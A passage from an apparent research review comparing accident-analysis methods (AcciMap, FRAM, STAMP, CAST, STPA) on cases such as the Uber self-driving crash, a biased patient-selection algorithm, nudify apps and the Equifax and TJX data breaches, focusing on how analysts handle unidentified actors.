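| Federal oversight relied on voluntary self-assessments without formal review | NTSB only |
| Arizona had no system for monitoring the safety of the tests | NTSB and press |
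| Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one | NTSB and press |
| New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests | NTSB and Uber's own safety review |
| Operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible | Press only |
| Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation | Press only |

"NTSB only" means that Macrae cites no other source, though other people may well have known. Still, outsiders would have struggled to establish that Uber lacked a safety plan. Journalists can photograph a badly lit sign, but they need access to the company to confirm that a document doesn't exist. Reporters did uncover some things that the NTSB had not explored, because they had sources inside Uber and obtained emails and presentations. A nudify app that one person runs from home has no employees who could act as sources.

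The final investigation also changed the account of how the car's driving system behaved. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but whenever it reclassified her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, it could no longer use her earlier movement to predict her path. When it did recognise an emergency, a built-in function delayed any response for one second in case of a false alarm. Police calculated that she would have cleared the car by walking another 2.1 feet, so that second may have mattered a great deal. Stanton's map correctly includes a box for the design of Uber's automation system, but he did not yet have the evidence to say what was wrong with the design.

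His map was still useful because it led him to recommend two drivers per car, which had been Uber's practice until five months before the crash. He also recommended leaving Volvo's safety systems on, but that would not have removed the one-second delay from Uber's software. An incomplete AcciMap can support good recommendations, but only about the factors it includes.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. An AcciMap does not rank factors this way, so readers will need something besides the diagram to tell which mattered most. The operator's phone and the absence of an international standard each get one box, although the evidence that the phone mattered is far stronger.

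Many things that contributed to the crash were not failures. Uber had told its operators to watch a display and log events on a tablet, so an operator who did the job properly still had to look away from the road. *The Accident Network (AcciNet)* (Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) introduces a successor to AcciMap for such cases and demonstrates it on the Uber collision. In an AcciNet, analysts connect failures and normal performance to each other and to the human and non-human actors involved. This would suit the office picture, where nothing in the chain malfunctioned.

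### How factors spread over the levels

In *The big picture on accident causation*, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020) combined 23 published AcciMaps from different fields into one. The combined map contains 5,587 contributing factors of 79 types. They found much the same types of factor in major accidents across fields, and found that factors usually associated with front-line workers, such as poor judgement, occur at several levels, including in government.

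*Why do work systems fail?* (Read, 2023) reports that about 84% of the factors are on the two lowest levels and only 4% are at the government and regulator levels combined. The 4% figure is misleading and does not show that upstream actors seldom matter much.

5,587 factors is too many for 23 ordinary AcciMaps. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 AcciMap studies and found an average of 40 factors in each. At that rate, 23 maps would have fewer than a thousand. Some of the 23 probably pool hundreds of minor incidents, which would add many factors at the lowest levels. In the 16 reviewed studies with comparable levels, the two lowest levels have about half of the factors, and government and regulators have almost a fifth.

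The spread also depends on who collected the evidence. Official or formal inquiry reports were a source for 18 of the 20 studies. An AcciMap of Australia's Black Saturday bushfires, based on a royal commission's report, has 12 factors at the government level. One of the other two studies used outdoor-activity organisations' own reports of 226 incidents. It has 30 factors at the level of people's actions, one at the level of regulators and none for government. An activity leader filling in a form is unlikely to mention government policy, even if it contributed to the incident. Government also surely has more to do with a bushfire that kills dozens of people than with a sprained ankle on a school trip.

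Investigators who look for upper-level factors find them. In the British trial, where Stanton had trained the investigators to search every level, 60% of the factors were above the two lowest levels. Some of these are weak explanations of a particular crash. Stanton's 2022 report includes, for example, a 13% rise in hospital emergency cases involving drink-driving and the lack of a crash-test rating scheme for motorcycles, both of which describe the whole country rather than one crash. Stanton acknowledges that the higher a factor is, the harder it is to prove that it influenced the collision, but an investigator who insists on proof will be left with only factors related to the driver and the road.

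### Hidden actors on an AcciMap

Not knowing an actor's name causes little trouble until the last step. HPOG advises analysts to leave individuals out of factors at the organisational level and above, and to write "inadequate pilot training" instead of naming the pilot. The office's IT staff could record the missing consent check as "app generates nude images without proof of consent", at the level of technical management, and link it to the picture at a lower level.

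The IT staff then need a recommendation and somebody to carry it out. Telling an unknown operator to ask for proof of consent will achieve nothing. HPOG's rule allows recommendations that compensate for a factor without removing it, so they could address one to the app store or the web host instead. This works only if they know of another actor who could have intervened.

Opaque actors are harder to include. If the analyst knows a payment company only from the logo on an app's page, they can put it on the ActorMap but have no factor to record for it on the AcciMap. HPOG's instructions state that gaps in a causal chain "must be filled" and that every chain should reach at least the organisational level. That is sensible advice for an investigator inside an oil company, who can go and ask. An outsider who followed it would end up writing "payment company failed to vet the seller" without evidence,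 just to fill the gap.

Barrow recommends marking the unknowns clearly, so that readers can tell which recommendations are based on evidence and which on judgement. For the payment company, the box could read "unknown: whether anyone checked the seller". Barrow adds that if the same level is unknown in case after case, that is a reason to recommend that somebody start collecting the information. A few dozen AcciMaps of deepfake incidents with the same unknown for payment companies would be quite a good argument for a reporting duty.

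An ActorMap can't include an unsuspected actor, since the analyst draws it up from what people already know. Looking for factors can correct some omissions. Stanton's AcciMap of the Uber crash includes the driver's phone and the nearby homeless shelter Herzberg was heading for, neither of which is on his ActorMap. But both had been in the news, whereas a company that adds hidden instructions to a chatbot leaves no such trace.

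### Do lists from past accidents help?

One possible remedy is a checklist. Salmon and colleagues recommend that analysts use their 79 types of factor in future AcciMaps, and Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020) argue in *Something for everyone* that the list suits any field. AcciMap originally had no such list, which they argue makes it harder to combine cases and may make analysts less consistent. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) set out to measure that consistency.

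A checklist can remind an analyst of factors to consider. The 79 types include "audits and inspections" and "financial pressures". The latter might prompt an analyst of the office picture to ask how the app made money, and so find the payment company. A list of actors would be more direct, and the eleven categories of technology that Ding and colleagues identified behind faked intimate images would be a reasonable start.

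Even good lists of actors are incomplete. Before the British trial, researchers had held workshops with road-safety experts and compiled 167 categories of actor, but the 37 real collisions required 256. The number of categories for international influences rose from 10 to 35, and for equipment and environment from 30 to 86. A list for AI incidents would probably be less complete, because road transport is an old field with well-known institutions. If earlier analysts never found the companies that add hidden instructions, the list will also omit those companies.

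The more serious danger is that analysts will treat the list as a set of answers. Barrow gives the example of a car that breaks through a crash barrier. The analyst may assume that the barrier's design was too weak and draw an arrow up to the people who set the standards, when somebody had installed it badly. If the analyst makes the same assumption in the next case, the factor begins to look well established just because it recurs. In deepfake cases, analysts could easily make the same mistake with "model maker did not filter nude images from the training data", which would be wrong whenever the model maker had filtered the data and somebody else had retrained the model afterwards.

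Barrow's crash data show that a factor can be present without causing the accident. Defective tyres were found on 49 vehicles in the sample, but they directly caused only 10 fatal collisions. An investigator who listed the tyres as a cause every time would have been wrong in about four cases out of five. Analysts do better to use a list of factors as a set of questions, and to put a factor on the map only when they have evidence from the case itself. Barrow also recommends that a panel of experts review doubtful factors.

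### FRAM: functions instead of actors

FRAM, developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, lets the analyst map what a system does before establishing who does it. Hulme and colleagues describe four steps. The analyst identifies the system's functions, works out how much each one varies in practice, links them to see how the variations combine, and looks for ways to monitor or dampen the unwanted ones. Hollnagel uses the term "functional resonance" for several ordinary variations coinciding to produce a highly unusual outcome.

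Each function has six aspects, which analysts draw as the corners of a hexagon. For the office picture, one function might be "host the image generator":

- *Input*, which starts the function or is what it transforms: a customer's order for web hosting.
- *Output*, the result: an app that anyone can reach online.
- *Precondition*, which must hold before the function can begin: an approved customer account.
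- *Resource*, which the function uses while it runs: servers and electricity.
- *Control*, which supervises or adjusts it: rules on acceptable use, and decisions about complaints.
- *Time*, which limits when or for how long it runs: the period the customer has paid for.

The analyst links two functions when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. For example, the app being online is a precondition for "generate the fake picture", and the decisions from "handle complaints" are a control on hosting.

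Suppose the host normally takes two days to two weeks to decide on a complaint, and an earlier victim complained ten days ago. The payment company reviews new sellers once a month, and this seller's review is due on Friday. On Wednesday evening the man in accounts finds the app online and pays by card. If the host had decided sooner, or the review had fallen a few days earlier, he might have found the app gone or been unable to pay. Neither company did anything unusual that week, so an analyst looking only for failures could miss both delays.

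This model contains no actors, so it would be equally accurate whether the host were a large cloud company, a small firm abroad or the app's operator using its own server. Empty aspects are also informative. If the analyst can find nothing that acts as a control on hosting, a safeguard is missing, whoever the host may be.

FRAM can sometimes reveal an actor nobody had suspected. Suppose the IT staff establish that the app uses a well-known public model, and that the version its maker released can't produce nude images. Then "generate the fake picture" needs a resource the model maker did not supply, and somebody must have performed a function such as "retrain the model on nude images". The analyst infers this role from a gap between two functions, which is difficult to do from a list of names.

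The inference doesn't show how many actors fill the role. For the chatbot, an analyst might add the function "give the model standing instructions". Three companies may each have written some of those instructions, but the diagram would still have one hexagon, just as it would if one company had written them all.

Of the 73 accident analysis studies up to July 2018 that Hulme and colleagues reviewed, only four used FRAM, while 20 used AcciMap. Stanton and two other experts also rated FRAM slower and harder to use. In Stanton's FRAM analysis of the Uber collision, 7 of the 13 functions, including "classify obstacles", "warn driver" and "check road for traffic", had not worked as safe operation required. All 13 concern the car, the operator or the pedestrian, and Stanton considers FRAM's omission of governments and regulators a limitation. This omission seems to be more a habit than a rule,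 since Hulme and colleagues say that functions can also be organisational. An analyst could add "authorise road tests", but a FRAM diagram lacks the empty top row that serves as a reminder in an AcciMap.

Leaving out the actors first causes a problem at the second step, because the analyst can't say how much a function varies without knowing how somebody normally performs it. The range of two days to two weeks in the example above is invented. The real range would have to come from the host's records or from many people who had complained to the host, and if the host is unnamed, nobody knows whose records to request.

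The diagram also doesn't show when one party performs several functions. The functions and links are the same whether an independent company hosts the app or the operator runs its own server. An independent host's control over hosting is a check on the operator, but there is no point in complaining to the host if the operator would be deciding on complaints about itself.

Some variation is also welcome. FRAM developed around work that people are trying to do safely, where steadier performance generally helps. In a nudify app, steadier performance would mean producing fake pictures more reliably. The variation worth dampening is in the functions that restrain the app, such as handling complaints. FRAM draws every function as the same hexagon, so the analyst has to decide which functions those are.

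Even for those functions, "decisions about complaints" under *control* leaves much unspecified. The employee who reads the complaints may have no authority to close an account, and the manager with that authority may never see the complaints.

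## Analysing control: STAMP and CAST applied to AI incidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents built around gaps like the one between the employee who reads a host's complaints and the manager who can close accounts. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying it to an accident. The analyst looks for everyone who could have kept the system safe and asks why they didn't.

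### Safety as a control problem

Engineers have traditionally treated an accident as a chain of failures, which they try to prevent by making each part more reliable. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this approach covers too few of today's accidents. Software in particular usually does what its developers intended, but that may be unsafe where people use it. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which somebody or something must keep the system's behaviour within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical plant's reactor.

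The host of the app behind the office picture can illustrate the main terms:

- A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough: an app that undresses people without their consent is open to the public.
- A *safety constraint* is a limit that keeps the system out of that state: the host must not keep such an app online.
- A *controller* is a person, organisation or piece of software that can enforce the constraint: the manager who decides about accounts.
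- A *control action* is what the controller does to enforce it: closing the app's account.
- *Feedback* is the information the controller gets about whatever it controls: complaints from victims.
- A *process model* is the controller's picture of what is going on, which feedback should keep up to date: the manager's belief that this customer sells an ordinary photo editor.

Controllers act on their process models, so a competent, well-meaning manager may leave the account open because of a false belief. Dobbe takes from Leveson's work four conditions that a controller must meet: the right goal, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate model of the process. At the host, the employee can observe but lacks the power to act, and the manager has that power but doesn't observe. The app's operator can do both and understands the app, but has the wrong goal, which better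 feedback would not change.

An analyst can still include the operator as part of the process that others have to control. The analyst can then usefully ask who could have constrained the operator and what prevented them from doing so. Analysts who apply CAST to data breaches face the same problem with hackers.

STAMP has a practical advantage when actors are unidentified, because Leveson measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability of a failure. Anyone with access to the app can check whether it would stop an unknown colleague from faking a picture, even though nobody can estimate how likely he is to do so.

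Leveson also sorts causes into three levels. The lowest is "what" happened, such as an explosion. The middle is "who" and "how", such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a warning. The highest is "why", the systemic conditions that allowed the rest. These conditions recur across many accidents, so correcting them does the most good. But many of Leveson's examples, such as complacency and pressure to produce, are conditions inside an organisation, so an investigator can't examine them without knowing which organisation was involved.

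### The five steps of CAST

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the US Department of Defense. Three of its data scientists, Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, followed these steps, each of which answers a different question:

1. *Assemble basic information.* What was the loss, which hazard led to it, which constraint should have prevented it, and what happened beforehand?
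2. *Model the control structure.* Who or what could constrain whom, and what feedback did each controller receive?
3. *Analyse each component.* What was each controller responsible for, what part did it play in the loss, and why did it act as it did?
4. *Identify flaws in the control structure.* What was wrong with how authority, information and communication were arranged across the whole system?
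5. *Create an improvement programme.* What should change?

The "why" in the third step is the hardest part to answer fairly, because a decision often looks foolish to someone who knows how it turned out. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* list this hindsight bias and a focus on blame among the common traps.

### Incident 124: an algorithm that overlooked sick patients

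Some American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. The care is expensive, so places are limited. In Incident 124 of the AI Incident Database, a health system used an algorithm to help decide who got a place.

The developers had trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically got a place in the programme, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. As Kroll and colleagues explain, Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill they were. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

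In the first step, Walsh and colleagues define the loss as death or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients, and the safety constraint is that it must enrol them. Their control structure has the patients at the bottom and four controllers above them. The algorithm receives clinical data and either enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol them. Administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and machine-learning (ML) engineers train it on the old claims.

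| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Reasons Walsh and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box; they had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| ML engineers | Create a model for distributing those resources | Chose the imperfect stand-in | They knew too little about the medical and social context; no better measure was available; they had no feedback from use |
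| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Failed to assign some of them | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Failed to assign some of them | The model assigned patients automatically; they trusted it; they had a similar bias |

In the fourth step, Walsh and colleagues examine the whole structure and find three flaws. The first is that the algorithm had a great deal of authority. Doctors evaluated patients only after it had scored them, and it did not refer anyone below the 55th percentile.

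Second, the doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback about the algorithm's decisions and how well it performed once in use. Walsh and colleagues suggest counting the active chronic conditions of the patients the algorithm enrolled. If the counts had consistently been higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same score, somebody could have noticed the problem much earlier.

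Third, doctors and administrators understood the patients' circumstances and the engineers understood how the model assigned its scores, but the two groups were not sharing this knowledge, so each lacked what the other knew.

Walsh and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Include subject experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
- Train the algorithm to predict something closer to medical need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
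- Collect and publish its decisions, without identifying patients, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends for different groups.
- Try other ways of dividing the work, such as having the algorithm advise doctors or audit their decisions.

The second recommendation, a new prediction target, is probably the strongest because it comes closest to a redesign that removes the hazard. The other three mostly add or rearrange checks. Some researchers worry that extra controls make a system more complex and so create new risks. Kroll and colleagues accept Leveson's answer that a control can help if the analyst derives it from an explicit model of the system and checks it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, since this can reduce both risk and complexity. The fourth recommendation is the weakest, because giving doctors the final decision works only if they don't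 share the algorithm's bias, and Walsh and colleagues had already concluded that they do.

### What the analysis needed from inside

Walsh and colleagues name neither the health system nor the developer, but this doesn't weaken most of their analysis. Their controllers are roles, and anyone who knows roughly how hospitals work could have listed these roles and their responsibilities. The recommendations are also addressed to roles, and would apply just as well to another hospital with a similar algorithm.

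The reasons in the table's last column are harder to establish without access. The reason for the algorithm's behaviour is the easiest, since an outsider only needs to know what it was trained to predict. But discovering the disparity still required both the scores and the patients' health records. To learn why the administrators approved the model, or how far the doctors trusted it, an investigator would normally have to ask them or read their records. Walsh and colleagues cite no interviews or internal documents for these answers.

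Walsh and colleagues say that the engineers had limited awareness of the social context, while Kroll and colleagues say that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that using costs as a stand-in concealed it. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Engineers who had never thought about bias would need to learn about it, and those who were already checking for it would need a better check.

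The other doubtful reason is that no better measure of medical need was available. The second recommendation proposes one, the number of active chronic conditions. Perhaps the engineers didn't have those data, or had them and never considered using them. An outsider couldn't tell which, though an engineer on the project could probably say in a few minutes.

### Seven losses and fourteen hazards

Walsh and colleagues also coded 100 AIID incidents and found 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These occurred mainly with mobile AI systems, often because the system failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Losses of freedom and of income or benefits were also common, and came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The common hazards in those systems were imposing sanctions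 and withholding benefits.

This kind of coding doesn't require identifying anyone involved, since a car that gets too close to a pedestrian is a hazard whoever built it. Walsh and colleagues also found that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, so an analyst could compare them with accidents in other fields. The database's editors could add a hazard field and fill it in for many incidents whose developer they will never identify.

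But listing losses and hazards is only part of the first step of CAST. Walsh and colleagues present a full analysis only of Incident 124, which researchers had already studied closely. The 100 coded incidents therefore don't show that an analyst could complete the other four steps from ordinary news reports.

Walsh and colleagues selected incidents using labels from CSET, which had annotated only some of the database. They took the annotated AI incidents that involved tangible harm or a near miss. *Tangible harm* means injury, loss or damage to a specific entity, and a *near miss* is an imminent risk of such harm.

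A faked nude picture mostly harms the victim's dignity and privacy, so it would probably not qualify unless she also lost something like her job. A voice-cloning scam would qualify if somebody paid. The selection therefore includes some incidents with unknown actors, but probably few of the faked sexual images. It also excludes harm that falls on no particular person, such as a loss of public trust in genuine recordings. The 14 hazards are a reasonable starting point for a car crash or a wrongly stopped benefit, but the analyst would probably have to write a new hazard for the office picture.

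### Drawing the control structure beforehand

STAMP also has a method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for systems that haven't yet caused a loss. In the tutorial *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) explains that analysts use CAST to find the inadequate control behind an accident and STPA to find inadequate control in a design.

STPA begins like CAST, with losses, hazards and a control structure. The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: the controller doesn't take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or not long enough. For example, a web host might never close a nudify app's account, close a victim-support site's account by mistake, close the app's account a month late, or suspend it for only a day. For each unsafe action, the analyst works out what could lead to it.

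*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and text-to-image tools. It found that the steps carry over to AI with some adaptations, such as accounting for components that change roles. For example, a doctor controls an AI assistant they are free to ignore, but the assistant controls the doctor if the hospital requires doctors to follow it.

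Boundaries were hard to set for the image tools because people can use them for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone could control a particular hazard, so they drew a narrower boundary around making and publishing a specific image. Within it, a user chooses the prompt, filters may screen the prompt and the result, and somebody decides whether to publish. This boundary would suit the office picture well. It leaves out whoever trained the model, but Rismani and colleagues cover training in a separate diagram.

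The researchers chose these cases partly because they could work closely with the teams involved. For the insulin pump, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image tools, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The study is good evidence that STPA works for AI when developers cooperate, but it can't show how much an outsider could do alone.

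In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) suggests that a company that had already carried out an STPA could start a CAST quickly after an incident, because both methods use the same kind of control structure. Investigators would begin with a diagram and a list of unsafe control actions to check.

This is plausible, but Mylius gives no example of an investigation that started this way. Most of the time saved would be in the second step. Investigators would still have to find out why people acted as they did and check the diagram against how the company actually worked at the time. Leveson notes that accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings, and an old diagram is least reliable after a change.

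The work need not be prohibitive for a large company. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The operator of a nudify app has no such incentive to prevent incidents, but a regulator could do the analysis instead. Mylius says that an STPA can extend to regulators, incident-reporting bodies and providers of computing power or networks. A regulator could draw one control structure for nudify apps in general, including hosts, app stores and payment companies. Investigators could then adapt it to each new case, though they would need to confirm each part, as with a checklist for an AcciMap.

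### CAST with hidden actors

An analyst can include an unnamed actor in the control structure as a role. CAST also makes it easier to notice that a controller can often constrain somebody without knowing who they are. The host can close the app's account, and the payment company can stop the payments, with only an account number. If the office's IT staff can identify either company, they can approach it even if the operator's name never comes out.

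The case is worse if the man in accounts downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, because there may be no account to close. The model maker had some control before releasing the model, and the chat service has some once the picture is posted, but possibly nobody had any in between. A CAST diagram would be useful even if the man were never identified, because it would show that nothing was connected above him when he made the picture.

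CAST is hardest to complete when an actor is opaque, because the analyst needs to know what each controller believed. For example, the IT staff can probably find the published rules of the payment company whose logo appears on the app's page. They can infer from those rules that the company could have stopped the payments, but they can't see why it didn't. At least four explanations fit, one for each of Dobbe's conditions.

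| Possible explanation | What the company lacked | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told it about the seller | A way to observe | An easy way for victims to complain |
| The staff who read complaints couldn't suspend sellers | The power to act | More authority for those staff |
| The seller claimed to offer a photo editor, and reviewers believed it | An accurate process model | Testing what sellers actually offer |
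| It knew, and preferred to keep the fees | The right goal | A legal duty or a penalty |

Outsiders can sometimes rule out some of these explanations. Once the woman in the picture has complained and kept a copy, the company can no longer say that nobody told it, although her complaint doesn't show what it knew before. In their 2025 letter, the attorneys general had already told several payment companies about the trade as a whole. Apple and Google have removed nudify apps from their app stores, so they had the power to act, but the removals don't show whether they had known about the apps all along. An analyst should record all the explanations that remain, because choosing one without evidence could lead to the wrong remedy.

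Unsuspected actors are the hardest to deal with in CAST, as they are in AcciMap and FRAM. CAST offers a way to look for them, since every constraint needs somebody to enforce it and every controller needs feedback from somewhere. Rismani and colleagues often found a missing link between the people who build a model and those who collected its data. The data collectors may belong to a different group and have finished their work long before. An analyst who asks who controlled the training data may discover an unsuspected contributor.

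A mismatch between a system's behaviour and its known instructions can also be a clue to a missing controller. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, although neither the app company nor the model maker told it to. Either the model learned to do this in training or somebody else is giving it instructions. But if the hidden instructions agree with what the known companies wanted, the diagram will seem complete even though a controller is missing.

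### The edge of the diagram

Kroll and colleagues consider STAMP promising for AI but warn that an analysis "is only valid inside the frame it draws". They add that more detail inside the frame may make it easier to mistake a system that passes the analysis for a safe one. They also ask whether something is lost when analysts translate social harms into the language of safety engineering.

Incident 124 shows that these are real concerns. Walsh and colleagues based their boundary on the healthcare system, and their diagram leaves out a good deal. The programme's cost limited the number of places, but whoever set the budget does not appear as a separate controller. The old insurance claims appear as an input, but nobody in the diagram is responsible for the unequal use of care that made the claims misleading. None of the four recommendations deals with the number of places or with unequal access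 to care.

The safety constraint, "System must enroll high-risk patients", also omits race. An algorithm that overlooked sick Black patients and sick white patients equally often would break the constraint just as badly, and an algorithm that overlooked fewer people could still discriminate. Walsh and colleagues discuss discrimination throughout their analysis, but someone who tested a new algorithm against the constraint alone could miss it. A second constraint, that equally sick patients must have an equal chance of a place, would fix this.

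A STAMP analyst can reasonably reply that every account of an incident has a frame, even a database record with four fields, and that the frame of a CAST is at least written down, where other people can criticise it. Rismani and colleagues similarly say of STPA that a missing loss is easier to notice and challenge if analysts have to list the losses first. Analysts can also move the system boundary. Dobbe suggests that the boundary of a predictive policing system should include the places the data come from as well as those where police use the tool. The same approach in Incident 124 would bring unequal access to care into the analysis.

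False reassurance is also more of a concern with STPA than with CAST. A company might present an STPA as proof that its product is safe, but a CAST starts from a loss that has already happened, so it isn't a test the product can pass. People could still mistake a thorough CAST for a complete one.

These replies work best when the critic knows something about what is missing. A critic can easily notice that a diagram omits a hospital's budget, because everyone knows that hospitals have budgets, but few would notice that it omits a company that adds hidden instructions to somebody else's chatbot. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the work separately and compare their lists. Even a good comparison will reveal a missing company only if one of the analysts has thought of it.

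## When the attacker is never named: lessons from analyses of data breaches

A data breach, like a deepfake case, involves someone who means to do harm, and outsiders may not learn who it was for years, if ever. Researchers at MIT have nevertheless explained several large breaches using Cybersafety, their adaptation of CAST.

### Treating the attacker like the weather

Cybersafety analysts treat an attacker much as an engineer investigating a bridge collapse treats a storm. They ask why the system couldn't withstand it. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) explains that STAMP's causes of accidents already include outside disturbances that the system doesn't handle adequately. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) applied this idea to deliberate attacks, shifting the focus from the threat to the system structure that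 lets it succeed.

*Cyber Safety* (Salim and Madnick, 2016) applies CAST's steps to an attack that had already happened. When examining the system under attack, the analyst looks for "unhandled external disturbances" as well as physical failures and poor communication. The analyst also looks further back than the last few hours to months that a CAST's list of events normally covers, because some weaknesses behind a breach may have been there for years.

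Madnick (2022), in *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story*, describes the method in plainer terms. The analyst decides what needs protecting, then finds the controllers meant to protect it and whoever was meant to control them. His example is a bank robbery in which the burglar alarm failed. Most accounts would stop at the failed alarm, but the bank knew that the alarm was unreliable and had set aside money to replace it, which a manager then spent on marketing. Madnick calls this "semiconscious decision-making", because the manager took a risk without thinking about it. The analyst can discover all of this without knowing who the robbers were.

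A later study, *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (Kabanov and Madnick, 2020), added a second tool because "a cyberattack is not an accident". This tool, the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven phases, which begin with choosing a target (reconnaissance) and preparing the malicious code (weaponization) and end with taking the data. For each phase, the analyst looks for a hazard and for the safety constraint that should have prevented it.

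### Equifax

Between May and July 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package that Equifax used on a website for credit disputes. A US government team had warned the public about the flaw on 8 March, and three days later somebody published on GitHub working code for exploiting it.

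Kabanov and Madnick (2021), in *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, report 19 systemic failures on four levels.

| Level | Controllers | Examples of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system for detecting intrusions | It couldn't read encrypted traffic because its certificates had expired, so it let the traffic through without an alert |
| 2 | IT and security teams | A scan for the flaw looked in the wrong directory; the person running the website wasn't on the mailing list for the warning |
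| 3 | Managers, auditors, the board and the banks handling card payments | Managers put off known repairs; auditors didn't check on them; executives' pay depended on growth |
| 4 | Regulators and card brands | Regulators had little power to act before a breach; card brands relied on the banks to enforce their security standard |

The figure of 19 is really the number of control loops (pairs of control and feedback) in the diagram. Kabanov and Madnick's working paper concludes that one of these loops, through which the security team received government warnings, worked as it should.

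Kabanov and Madnick had unusually good evidence. They relied mainly on a Senate report, a House report and a lawsuit by the state of Indiana, all products of government investigations that had collected more than 45,000 pages of documents. A former Equifax executive who had supervised the breached system also reviewed their work. Kabanov and Madnick could therefore often explain why a control had failed. For example, internal auditors had criticised how Equifax patched its software in 2015. Managers promised to fix this by the end of 2016, but the auditors never checked whether they had.

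There was less evidence from outside Equifax. Two banks, JP Morgan Chase and Elavon, processed its card payments and were supposed to make it follow the card industry's security standard. Kabanov and Madnick give three reasons why they failed: the banks didn't want to lose a paying customer, Equifax's systems were complicated enough for it to misstate its compliance, and the banks had to rely on reports from an assessor that Equifax had hired. The working paper calls these "potential" reasons and says that an earlier breach, at the retailer TJX, helped to identify them. The 2021 article drops the word "potential". Neither version cites internal records from the banks. Even in one of the best-documented breaches, the analysts could see only part of what happened at the payment firms and inferred the rest by analogy with another case.

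### What the suspects' names would have added

The US Justice Department unsealed charges against four Chinese military officers over the Equifax breach on 10 February 2020, nearly two and a half years after Equifax announced it, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020). Kabanov and Madnick based their analysis on three documents, all published by May 2019. Their working paper came out seven months after the charges, and their article followed in June 2021, so they could have discussed the suspects. They mention neither the suspects nor the charges, and none of their findings depends on who the attackers were.

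The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* alleges that the suspects routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, used encrypted channels inside Equifax's network and wiped log files daily. The encrypted channels make the expired certificates look even more important. But the announcement doesn't explain how the attackers learned that Equifax was using the flawed software. Kabanov and Madnick could only guess, and they list as "unknown" whether Equifax had kept such details from public view.

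Fixing Equifax's failures would have stopped this attack, whoever was behind it. The attackers used a flaw that was already public, with a fix available, and Equifax's two main competitors had firewalls set up to block it. The attackers' identity may still matter, because a military unit is a much stronger opponent than an ordinary criminal gang and might have found another way into a well-defended Equifax.

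### TJX and Capital One

The TJX study is older and shorter. In 2005, hackers found a misconfigured Wi-Fi access point at one of the company's shops in Miami. They went undetected for about 18 months and may have stolen data from about 46 million payment cards. Salim and Madnick name the ringleader, Albert Gonzalez, once, and none of their findings is about him. They wanted to know why TJX was still using an encryption method it knew to be weak. Part of the answer is a November 2005 message in which the chief information officer proposed postponing an upgrade to save money and asked his staff to agree that the risks were small, which most of them did.

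Salim and Madnick recommended a dedicated executive for cyber security, whereas the Federal Trade Commission had proposed only that TJX make one or more employees accountable. But Canada's privacy regulator explicitly recommended better encryption and monitoring, which Salim and Madnick covered only through broader recommendations.

The public learned the name of the Capital One attacker almost immediately. According to BTW Media's *Capital One's metadata breach*, the FBI arrested Paige Thompson on 29 July 2019, the same day the bank announced the breach. The breach affected 106 million people.

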